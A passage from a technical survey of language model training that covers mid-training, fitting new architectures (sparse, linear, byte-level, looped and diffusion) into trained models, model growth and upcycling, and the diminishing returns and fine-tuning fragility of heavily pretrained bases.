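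Only code and math benefited much. In the largest model, mixing in code lowered the loss on Python programs from 2.17 to 1.89, and mixing in math lowered the loss on school math problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Other combinations of data and task made almost no difference. The gains were largest where the words and symbols in the mid-training data were much closer to the task's than those in ordinary web text. The researchers describe mid-training as a bridge that leaves fine-tuning with less to change, so the model forgets less.

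For code, starting early worked best. A mixture with 80 percent code gave the lowest loss when it was introduced after 12 billion tokens, but did much worse than one with 10 percent code when it was introduced after 105 billion. A larger share of code also didn't make up for a late start. Using 10 percent code from 42 billion tokens onward worked better than using 30 percent from 84 billion, even though the later start included about 13 billion tokens of code and the earlier one only 9 billion.

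Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less adaptable as pretraining goes on, but their learning-rate schedule could also explain the result. They used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate by more than 80 percent by 105 billion of 128 billion tokens. The late data may have arrived when the rate was too low for large updates. If so, raising it again would help.

The comparison with continued pretraining on code alone has the same problem. A mixture with 20 percent code led to a lower loss on Python and less forgetting than pure code, with about half as many code tokens. But the mixture was introduced after 12.6 billion tokens and the pure code after 83 billion, so the earlier start may explain some of the advantage.

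PRISM suggests the opposite. Runwal and colleagues gave the same mid-training to three checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. The two checkpoints taken before long-context extension reached 9.4 and 10.0 percent on AIME 2024, and the one taken after it reached 23.6 percent. The last checkpoint had also received more training beforehand, so it may simply have been a better model to start from.

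The reasons for starting mid-training late are mostly practical, and these experiments don't show that a model learns specialized material best at that point. Good specialized data are scarce, so developers save them for when each token has the most effect. Starting late also lets developers test many data mixtures on one pretrained model and postpone training on very long documents, which takes more compute than training on short ones. Some kinds of reasoning and alignment data may still work better when included from the beginning.

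### A recent recipe for coding agents

Software agents need training data that fits poorly into the other stages. A whole code repository can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but developers usually pretrain on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Pretraining data also contain almost no records of agents at work. Developers could add more of these records during fine-tuning, but long fine-tuning can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

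NVIDIA's solution, described in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, is to mid-train on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. About 41 percent of the mixture consists of real changes to software projects, often with the bug reports and discussions that led to them. Another 20 percent is whole repositories, with related files placed next to each other. Replayed pretraining data makes up 20 percent and agent records 10 percent. The rest is edit histories, system logs and other long documents.

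NVIDIA tested the recipe on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 3 billion active parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 12 billion. It then fine-tuned each model on 100 billion tokens, with and without the mid-training. In the SWE-bench tests, a model has to fix problems in real software, and DeepSWE has longer tasks written from scratch.

| Test | Lightning, without | Lightning, 500B tokens | Super, without | Super, 280B tokens |
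|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE | Not reported | Not reported | 11.7 | 15.7 |

The smaller model improved on every test in the table that it took. The larger one clearly improved only on DeepSWE, and its other scores changed by about as much as they could vary from run to run. NVIDIA trained each version only once.

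The agent records had a larger effect than their share of the data would suggest. In a shorter experiment with Lightning, mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 59.7 to 60.5 without them and to 63.5 with them. They also made the model less dependent on the software that connects it to its tools. Across six such programs, its average score rose from 48.1 to 59.8.

An agent's record alternates between its own actions and the responses of its tools, such as the contents of a file or the results of a test. NVIDIA's model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified when the loss excluded tool responses (37.8) than when it included them (27.5), although learning to predict them might be expected to teach a model how software behaves. Both scores are low because this experiment used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. Tool responses are often long and hard to predict, so training on them may crowd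 out learning about the agent's own decisions. The model still receives them as input during training, but its loss counts only the tokens that the agent wrote.

The learning rate involved a harder compromise. Higher rates brought larger gains on agent tasks, but after 100 billion tokens they had also damaged Lightning's mathematics, even with 20 percent replay:

| Learning rate | Score on MATH-500 |
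|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 79.7 |
| 0.00001 | 78.8 |
| 0.00003 | 74.3 |
| 0.00005 | 61.7 |

NVIDIA chose the highest learning rate for Lightning and the lowest for Super, which may help explain why Super gained less. In both cases the rate stayed constant after a warmup and fell only during fine-tuning, so mid-training doesn't require a falling rate, although one is common.

By the usual rule of thumb, Super's mid-training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. The long documents required some extra compute beyond that estimate. Lightning's mid-training took less than half as much compute as Super's. The longer of the two runs used 500 billion tokens, which would add about 3 percent to the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining in the earlier worked example. NVIDIA had assembled four times as much text, about 2 trillion tokens, for the final phase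 of pretraining alone. It didn't test whether using the mid-training tokens for extra pretraining or fine-tuning would have helped more.

### New ability or hidden ability?

A common view is that a model learns nearly all its skills in pretraining and that later stages mainly bring them out. If so, mid-training could never replace a training run from scratch that added new skills.

Some of PRISM's results fit this view. The Nemotron-H base model scored 4.2 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent. It must often have failed to give an answer in the required form, so its rise to 32.0 percent after mid-training overstates how much science it learned. In the main tests, mid-training also raised its MATH500 score from 49.5 to 76.6 percent, but a better prompt brought out much of the same ability in the base model. When prompted to reason step by step on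 200 of the problems, the base model solved 66.6 percent and the mid-trained model solved 61.6 percent.

But prompting didn't do this for the other models. On the same 200 problems, mid-training raised Granite's score from 16.9 to 75.5 percent and Llama's from 2.6 to 43.1 percent.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. If training only brings out a skill the base model already has, the trained model will succeed more often on its first attempt, but the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran this test on models with 100 million parameters in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated all the training data, as arithmetic problems told as short stories, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They counted an answer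 only if every step was correct.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on these problems but didn't increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, increased that share for harder problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on much harder problems from the start helped less because the model rarely earned a reward.

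The researchers then divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On the hardest problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Using most of the compute for mid-training worked best on problems like those in the training data, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked best on harder ones.

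Reinforcement learning also needed enough relevant examples in the pretraining data. In another experiment, that data included a new kind of story only in very simple problems. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to hard problems of the same kind when these simple problems made up 1 percent of the data, but not when they made up 0.1 percent or less. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether mid-training could have supplied the missing examples.

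NVIDIA's results suggest that mid-training can supply at least some of what pretraining leaves out. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, Lightning's scores rose by 2.3 to 4.7 points even when it had three or eight attempts at each problem. With so few attempts, the model may already have had the skill but rarely shown it. A test of file histories gives stronger evidence. The model reads every edit to a file and must write the final version exactly. The base model never succeeded. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training, an earlier checkpoint succeeded 1.3 percent of the time if the data had no edit histories and 29.8 percent if it included them. The model probably already knew how to apply a single edit and learned from the new data to keep track of many.

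## Can a new design be fitted into a model that is already trained?

Mid-training changes what a model can do but leaves its design alone. Developers can also change the design itself, through conversion. The details vary, but the usual recipe has four steps:

1. The developer replaces one part of a trained model and keeps most of the other weights.
2. With the old weights frozen, the new part trains to reproduce the outputs of the part it replaced.
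3. The developer unfreezes the whole model and trains it for a comparatively short time, so that the other parts adjust to the new one.
4. Post-training follows, as it would for any base model.

This works because a language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. If a new part gave exactly the same results as the old one, the rest of the model would work as before. The second step can be short because the old part's output gives the new part a target to match at every token.

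### What attention does and why its cost grows

Most conversions replace attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In "Ana lent Tom her bike and he lost it", the model needs to connect "it" with "bike". For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query q of the current token with the key k of every token so far and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

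weight of token s = exp(q · kₛ) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ)

The layer outputs the average of the values, using these weights. If the query of "it" matches the key of "bike" best, the value of "bike" dominates the output.

The thousandth token requires a thousand comparisons, so a text of L tokens requires about L²/2. A text of 131,072 tokens, which developers call 128K, requires 8.6 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the number. The model repeats these comparisons in every layer, usually in dozens of parallel units called heads. It also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes.

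### DeepSeek's switch to sparse attention

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a conversion of a large, widely used model. DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, which could already handle 128K tokens, and changed only the attention. In the new design, called sparse attention, a small component scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek calls this component the lightning indexer. Its score for an earlier token s is

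score = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

where j runs over the indexer's few heads, which have their own queries and keys, and the weights wⱼ depend on the current token. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention makes about 270 million comparisons per head instead of 8.6 billion. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison is much cheaper because it uses fewer heads and less precise numbers. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this cost still becomes a significant part of all attention costs in very long texts.

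An untrained indexer would choose tokens almost at random, so at the end of a 128K-token text it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of selecting any particular token. DeepSeek therefore began with a warm-up that trained only the indexer while the model kept using full attention. For each token, DeepSeek added up the attention weights from all heads, rescaled them to sum to 1, and trained the indexer to match this distribution by minimizing the KL divergence, as in distillation. The warm-up took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

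In the second stage, DeepSeek turned on token selection and trained all the parameters for 15,000 steps, or 943.7 billion tokens. The main model trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The indexer was still trained to match the attention weights, but only for the tokens it had selected. The learning rate was less than a hundredth of the rate used in the warm-up.

DeepSeek pretrained V3, this model's ancestor, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two conversion stages together used 6.4 percent as many, not counting post-training.

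DeepSeek released the converted model for testing as V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and it did about as well as its predecessor. Techzine reports that both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and that the new model's rating on Codeforces programming problems was 2121, up from 2046. Outside evaluators tested the model on long inputs, where sparse attention might be expected to do the most harm. It beat its predecessor on two such tests, by four points on one of them. DeepSeek cut its prices for developers by more than half.

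DeepSeek matched the training configurations of the two models to isolate the effect of sparse attention. But V3.2-Exp had also trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have made up for a small loss in quality. The results therefore show that the whole procedure preserved quality, but not that sparse attention is as good as full attention for the same amount of training.

Developers have since reused the two-stage recipe. *LatentIndex* (2026) applies it to the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a warm-up with full attention also helps when a model uses sparse attention from near the start of training, because the attention weights change rapidly in the first few hundred steps. MiniMax used the same warm-up to convert models that already had full attention.

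### Replacing attention with a running summary

Linear attention goes further and stops storing earlier tokens individually. Without the exponential and the division, the attention output would be Σ (q · kₛ) vₛ, which equals

(Σ vₛkₛᵀ) q

The part in parentheses is a matrix S that doesn't depend on the current query. The model can therefore keep this one matrix and update it after each token:

new S = S × G + vkᵀ

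G controls how much of the old summary to keep, and modern versions compute it from the text. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. But a summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text.

*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to linear attention. It copied the old attention weights into the new layers wherever the two designs had matching parts. Each new layer then trained for 100 million tokens to reproduce the output of the layer it was replacing. After that, the whole model trained for 250 to 700 million tokens to match the original model's next-token probabilities, and for a final 100 million tokens on longer texts.

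Converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours on eight AMD chips, and converting the largest cost less than $2,000. The smallest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.7 to 68.2, and the largest model's fell from 83.4 to 77.5. Scores on several easier tests hardly changed or even rose. The losses were more serious when the models had to use a lot of earlier text. The converted models had trouble with complex tasks on long inputs, and a converted reasoning model gained less than the original from writing longer answers.

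The order of the steps mattered. When Goldstein and colleagues skipped the layer-by-layer imitation, the loss leveled off at a higher value, and longer training didn't help. An earlier method, SUPRA, used 100 billion tokens, but its 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.1 on MMLU. The original model scored 62.4, and guessing would score 25.

Another way to limit the damage is to keep full attention in a few layers. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu et al., 2025) looked for the layers that need it most. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B was given both kinds of attention, and the model was trained with random combinations of the two before a search for the combinations that worked best. Only two layers were critical for MMLU, and two or three, not necessarily the same ones, were critical for finding information in a text. The final model uses full attention in two of its 28 layers and attention to only nearby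 tokens in two more.

Conversion took 50 billion tokens of training with the non-attention layers frozen, then 350 billion training the whole model on data that included more math and code.

| Model | MMLU | Math average | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.5 | 38.4 | 241 |
| Converted, after 50 billion tokens | 58.1 | 34.9 | 2,883 |
| Converted, after 400 billion tokens | 60.8 | 49.6 | 2,885 |

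The speeds are for inputs of 64,000 tokens on one chip. The converted model was slightly worse than the original until the second stage, so its later lead in math probably comes from the added data. The converted model also has about 2 billion parameters, half a billion more than the original.

Such searches now require less computation. *DASH* (2026) describes one that takes minutes on a single chip. The resulting models, based on Qwen2.5-3B, were better than Jet-Nemotron at finding information in long inputs and about as good on general tests.

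### From tokens to bytes

A model that reads tokens has no direct access to the letters inside them, which makes tasks such as spelling harder. A model could read bytes instead, each of which is one letter in ordinary English text, but the sequences would be at least four times as long and take more computation to process. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the extra computation by keeping the large network of Olmo 3 7B and adding small networks around it. One groups bytes into patches about the size of tokens and passes them to the large network. Another turns the large network's output back into bytes.

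The first stage used 9.8 billion tokens of text. The large network stayed frozen while the new parts learned to place boundaries where the old tokens had ended, to give the large network similar input to before, and to assign each old token the same probability as before. The second stage trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. The two stages together used 0.8 percent as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B's pretraining.

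| Test area | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Math | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 |

Part of Bolmo's gain on character tasks comes from 75 million tokens of training data aimed at that skill. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 further on the same data without changing its design, and they attribute most of Bolmo's remaining losses in performance to the extra training.

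The team also found a way to avoid repeating post-training. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of an Olmo 3 checkpoint trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo's large network. With no further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, slightly above the Olmo checkpoint's 66.9. This doesn't always work, because the added weights must remain compatible with the new parts.

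### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped model passes its text through some of its layers several times before it predicts the next token. This lets it do more computation on a hard problem without more weights. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted ordinary pretrained models into looped ones. They kept 16 of the 22 layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters: four at the start, eight to repeat and four at the end. They raised the average number of loops gradually during training, which took less compute than using many loops throughout.

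The first 26 billion tokens were ordinary web text, so that the model could recover from losing layers. The next 26 billion mixed web text with math and general instruction data. The table compares the result with an unchanged TinyLlama trained on the same 52 billion tokens.

| Model | School math (GSM8K) | MMLU | Science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, unchanged | 45.2 | 44.4 | 36.5 |
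| Looped, 1 pass | 26.5 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Looped, 32 passes | 51.2 | 44.8 | 37.7 |

With 32 passes, each token goes through 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers, twelve times as many as in the original. The looped model gains six points in math but is therefore much slower, although McLeish and colleagues report that looped models remain competitive at equal compute. The recovery phase was important, because without it the looped model scored 52.7 on an easier science test, compared with 61.2 for an unchanged model with the same training.

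A repeated block must take its own output as input, but it learned during pretraining to process the output of a different layer. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a later study of this kind of conversion, treats that mismatch as a central problem.

### From writing left to right to filling in blanks

The change is larger when conversion alters the training task. A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills in several at a time, using the text on both sides of each gap, which can make it faster than a model that writes one token after another. In *LLaDA2.0* (2025), Bie, Cao and colleagues converted two left-to-right Ling models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, into diffusion models.

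Converting a left-to-right model into a diffusion model in one step tends to make training unstable and destroy knowledge. The team instead began by treating the left-to-right model as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token. They raised the block size in steps from 1 to 4,096, trained at that size on a large amount of text, then gradually reduced it to about 32, which makes the model faster to run. The token that marks a gap could also make training unstable, because it had never appeared in the original training and its weights had shrunk toward zero. Resetting those weights risked damaging the rest of the model, so the team added random noise to the token's representation early in the conversion.

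Bie and colleagues don't report how many tokens the conversion took. The total was probably more than 100 billion, since they rejected one technique because it stopped helping beyond that amount.

Over 47 tests, the smaller model averaged 64.3 and its left-to-right version 65.8, while the larger model averaged 73.2 and its left-to-right version 72.2. Some individual scores changed more. On AIME 2025, the smaller model fell from 47.7 to 36.7 and the larger one rose from 55.9 to 60.0. All these models had gone through post-training, which may account for some of the differences. After extra training to make its predictions more confident, the larger model generated text about twice as fast as left-to-right models of similar size.

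### Longer inputs

Extending a model to longer texts usually requires no new parts, but it changes how the model represents positions. Many models rotate parts of each query and key by an angle equal to the token's position times a constant, so the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. If a model was trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, larger distances produce some angles that did not occur in training. Developers can shrink the angles so that a distance of 60,000 tokens produces the angles that 30,000 did before. A common method, YaRN, does this mainly for the slowest rotations and leaves the fast ones, which distinguish neighboring tokens, largely unchanged.

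Bie and colleagues used YaRN to double their two models' context limit to 64,000 tokens without further training, and accuracy fell in both. Training on long documents, as in Olmo 3's long-context extension, helps a model adapt to a longer context. A developer can combine this training with another conversion, as DeepSeek did when it trained its sparse attention on the same kind of long documents it had used to extend V3.1 to 128K tokens.

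### How much training the conversions took

| Change | Further training tokens | Share of the original pretraining tokens | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 946 billion | 6.4% | MMLU-Pro: 85.0 to 85.0 |
| Linear attention, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 billion | 0.004% | MMLU: 71.7 to 68.2 |
| Mostly linear attention, Jet-Nemotron 2B | 400 billion | 2.2% | MMLU: 59.5 to 60.8 |
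| Bytes, Bolmo 7B | 49 billion | 0.8% | Math: 55.3 to 48.9 |
| Looped layers, TinyLlama | 52 billion | 1.7% | GSM8K: 45.2 to 51.2, against equal training without loops |
| Diffusion, LLaDA2.0 100B | Not reported | Unknown | Average: 72.2 to 73.2 |
| Longer inputs, Olmo 3 32B | 100 billion | 1.8% | Input limit raised to 65,000 tokens |

The shares for the Qwen2.5 models assume 18 trillion tokens of pretraining. The budgets differ more than a thousandfold, partly because the goals differ. RADLADS accepted some loss of quality to keep its training budget small, while DeepSeek needed to replace a model already in use. Some of the larger budgets also included training on new data that would have improved the old design too.

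### What a converted model shows about a design

Conversion lets researchers test a design in a capable model using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Gu and colleagues concede that designs chosen this way may not be the best ones for training from scratch. But they argue that a design that fails in conversion is unlikely to succeed in pretraining, so conversion can at least rule out bad ideas.

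Results from Goldstein and colleagues cast doubt on that argument. They found that RWKV-6, a form of linear attention developed for pretraining, performed poorly in conversion until they removed some of its features. A normalization step found in many such designs made training unstable in models with about 14 billion parameters or more. Other components that seem important in pretraining had little or no effect. They suggest that a short conversion gives a model too little training to make use of a mechanism the original lacked. The imitation stage adds to the bias against new mechanisms, because its loss is lowest when the new part behaves exactly like the old one. Conversion can therefore understate how well a design would perform in a model trained from scratch.

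Fitting a new design into a trained model can also favor the wrong variant of that design. When Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo faster by using longer patches, merging the most common pairs of tokens worked better than merging the pairs that were easiest to predict, although earlier work on byte models had found the opposite. They suspect that merging common pairs worked better because it kept the model closest to its pretrained state, and that only training from scratch could settle the question.

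A converted model can also make a design look better than it is, because much of its knowledge comes from the old weights. Goldstein and colleagues found that starting the new attention layers with random weights instead of copied ones gave worse but still surprisingly reasonable results. They take this as a sign that the model stores facts mainly in other layers. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence for a new kind of attention. Long inputs and long chains of reasoning test the replaced part more directly, and the RADLADS models did worst on these.

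Comparing a converted model with one that had the new design from the start seldom isolates the effect of the design either. Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher on science questions than BLT, a byte model trained from scratch, but Bolmo also benefited from Olmo 3's data. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained from scratch, that was competitive with Llama 3 8B and beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. A converted model might not gain as much of that ability, because it learned most of what it knows by predicting text from left to right.

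In the most direct comparison, McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models of the same design on the same 120 billion tokens, one starting from layers of Llama 3.2 1B and the other from random weights. The model that started from Llama layers had a lower loss for almost the whole run and higher accuracy on every test at the end. By extrapolating the curves, the researchers estimated that the model that started from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up, and probably more.

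That is a large head start for anyone who already has a trained model and can only do a short run. But leading developers pretrain on many trillions of tokens, well past the estimated crossing point, and the experiment used models with about a billion parameters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conversion saves compute in short runs, but much weaker evidence that a converted model would match a model of the same design trained from scratch at full scale.

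## Can a trained model be made larger, and when does reusing it stop paying?

Conversion gave the small looped models a large head start, but more training might have erased it. More training might also erase the head start from model growth, which builds a larger model from a smaller trained one.

### Three ways to grow a model

Stacking makes a model deeper by copying its layers. A developer can stack four copies of a trained eight-layer model to get 32 layers. The new model initially predicts worse than the old one, because the ninth layer is a copy of the first but receives the output of the eighth. Further training has to repair this mismatch.

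Widening adds units within each layer. To double a unit, the developer copies it and halves the weights on its output. If the unit produces h and the next layer multiplies it by v, then

(v/2)h + (v/2)h = vh

so the wider model initially gives the same predictions as the old one. But exact copies also receive identical updates and would stay identical, so some methods split the weights unevenly.

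Sparse upcycling turns an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture of experts. Many of the model's layers contain a network that processes each token separately. The developer makes several copies of this network, which become the experts, and adds a small router that chooses which experts handle each token. The experts become different as they train on different tokens. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) improved language and image models this way, using about half as much additional compute as the original pretraining. The upcycled models also beat mixtures of experts trained from scratch with twice as much compute as the upcycling used.

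### Early speed-ups from stacking

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, compared several ways of growing a model. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, expanded it to 1.1 billion parameters with each method, and trained the result on another 97.5 billion tokens. The table shows how much faster each method was than training from scratch, including the compute used to train the small model.

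| Source of the new weights | Deeper model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from old weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Calculated from old weights by a learned formula | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Stacking worked best even though it disturbs the model's predictions, so preserving them turned out to matter little. In a larger test, a stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary one reached after 300 billion. Du and colleagues call this a 54.6 percent speed-up, because 300/194 is 1.546. It amounts to about 35 percent fewer training tokens.

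The small models in these experiments had trained on only 10 billion tokens, as they might if a developer planned the growth in advance and started small to save compute. A developer who wants to enlarge a finished model starts from one that has trained on trillions of tokens, and later work found that the amount of earlier training affects the results.

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) found that the advantage of upcycling shrinks as the dense model gets larger and its original training gets longer. Upcycling remains useful when the second stage is short. In one example, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, then upcycled and trained on another 0.4 trillion, matches a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion, so the original 2 trillion tokens count in full.

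### A law of diminishing returns

Liew and Kato (2025), in *From Acceleration to Saturation*, extended this work to stacking, widening and continued pretraining. They trained models with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters on web text and saved checkpoints at different points in training. They then either continued training these checkpoints on code or mathematics, or doubled the model's size and continued on web text. The project took about 3,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $6,000.

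One formula fitted all four cases:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

L is the loss on the second-stage data, D₁ the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The other letters are positive constants that depend on the method:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training.
- A sets the overall scale of the part that training can remove.
- D₁^(−α₁) shrinks as the first stage gets longer, so a better-trained base gives a better start.
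- D₂^(−α₂) is the usual gain from more second-stage training.
- α₃ ln D₁ reduces that gain, and does so more for a longer first stage.

The last term is the new finding. Without it, the formula's typical error rose from 0.0028 to 0.0078 for stacking, but only from 0.0016 to 0.0021 for code. Liew and Kato also tried a simpler formula for continued pretraining that used only the total D₁ + D₂. Its error on code was 0.021, so tokens of earlier web text are not interchangeable with tokens of code.

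### A worked example

To cover models of different sizes, Liew and Kato add a term B × N^(−β), where N is the number of parameters before growth. For stacking, they give A = 33.394, α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119, α₃ = 0.003, B = 22.471, β = 0.173 and E = 0.041. For training from scratch on D tokens, where N is the model's full size, their formula is

L = 10.383 × D^(−0.092) + 10.085 × N^(−0.105) + 0.041

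Suppose a developer has two models with 100 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 10 trillion, and stacks each to 200 billion parameters. The exponent of D₂ is −0.119 + 0.003 × ln 10¹², or −0.036, for the first model and −0.029 for the second. Multiplying the second-stage tokens by ten therefore reduces the part of the loss that depends on the number of tokens by 8.0 percent for the first model and 6.5 percent for the second, compared with 19 percent for a model trained from scratch.

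| Second-stage tokens | Base trained on 1 trillion | Base trained on 10 trillion | Fresh run on the second-stage tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.435 | 1.424 | 1.514 |
| 10 trillion | 1.346 | 1.353 | 1.358 |
| 20 trillion | 1.321 | 1.332 | 1.318 |

After a second stage of 1 trillion tokens, both stacked models perform much better than the model trained from scratch. Training from scratch would take about 3.1 trillion tokens to match the first stacked model and 3.6 trillion to match the second. The second model's base was pretrained on 9 trillion more tokens than the first's, but this saves only another half a trillion tokens later.

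With a longer second stage, the 1-trillion-token base overtakes the 10-trillion-token base after about 4 trillion tokens of second-stage training. The model trained from scratch overtakes the 10-trillion-token base at about 12 trillion tokens and the 1-trillion-token base at about 17.5 trillion. Beyond that point, the developer would have done better to train from scratch, even though the old model's pretraining was already done.

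Liew and Kato define the break-even point as the number of tokens per stage at which the two stages, if equally long, do only as well together as a fresh run the length of one stage. They put it at 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model, and lower for larger models. For code, they estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch overtakes one pretrained on 10 trillion tokens once each has trained on more than 300 billion tokens of code. That comparison covers only the loss on code, not anything else the pretrained model has learned.

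### How far to trust the break-even point

These estimates extrapolate from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer and second stages of at most a few hundred billion tokens. They are very sensitive to α₃, which the paper reports to only one significant digit. In the longest stacking runs, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on 74 billion tokens, doubled in size, and then trained on another 258 billion. The measured loss was 2.16, but the constants above give 1.93. Raising α₃ to 0.0033, which rounds to the same published value, removes most of this difference. It also moves the break-even point for the 100-billion-parameter model from trillions of tokens to less than 10 billion. The 13-trillion-token figure therefore illustrates how the law works but isn't reliable enough for planning.

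The experiments also don't clearly show a longer first stage ever making the final result worse. In the half-billion-parameter runs, Liew and Kato compared bases trained on 9 billion and 74 billion tokens:

| Second-stage tokens | Base trained on 9 billion | Base trained on 74 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

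The advantage of the longer first stage halved but didn't disappear. Random variation between runs was about 0.0012 to 0.0016. The smallest models showed signs of a reversal, but too slight to distinguish from noise. Liew and Kato also tried a modified law that fits the longest runs better. It still predicts a reversal, but only after more training than they could run and at a point where noise would hide it.

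There is good evidence that extra pretraining brings diminishing benefits to later stages, but much less evidence for the stronger claim that a heavily trained base eventually becomes a handicap.

### Heavily trained models can be harder to fine-tune

Other research did find cases in which more pretraining made the final model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on an instruction-following test, and about 2 percent lower on several general tests. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.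 Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later ones had both more pretraining and a lower rate. To separate these effects, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Eventually this extra damage outweighed the gains from pretraining, and the loss after adding noise rose.

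Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped, but in four of the six tasks shown, performance on the original web text still got worse with longer pretraining.

The effect didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If it depends on the number of tokens per parameter, many large models may be well below the ratio at which it begins. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter when the decline began, compared with a total of about 430 for the 7-billion-parameter models and about 170 in pretraining for Olmo 3 32B. But Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900, and nobody has established that this ratio determines when the decline begins.

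### Falling learning rates and fragile weights

Later studies suggest that the learning rate causes much of the damage. The one-weight model used earlier to explain annealing shows why. Without noise, each training step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ηh exceeds 2, every step overshoots and leaves the weight farther away. A learning rate of η therefore keeps a model out of regions where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Cutting the rate to a tenth lets the model settle where the curvature is up to ten times as high.

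Fine-tuning then moves the weight away from its best value by some distance d, which raises the old loss by

½hd²

The same change does more damage where the curvature, or sharpness, is higher. Real networks are trained with more complicated methods, and researchers have not proved that the rule holds exactly for these networks.

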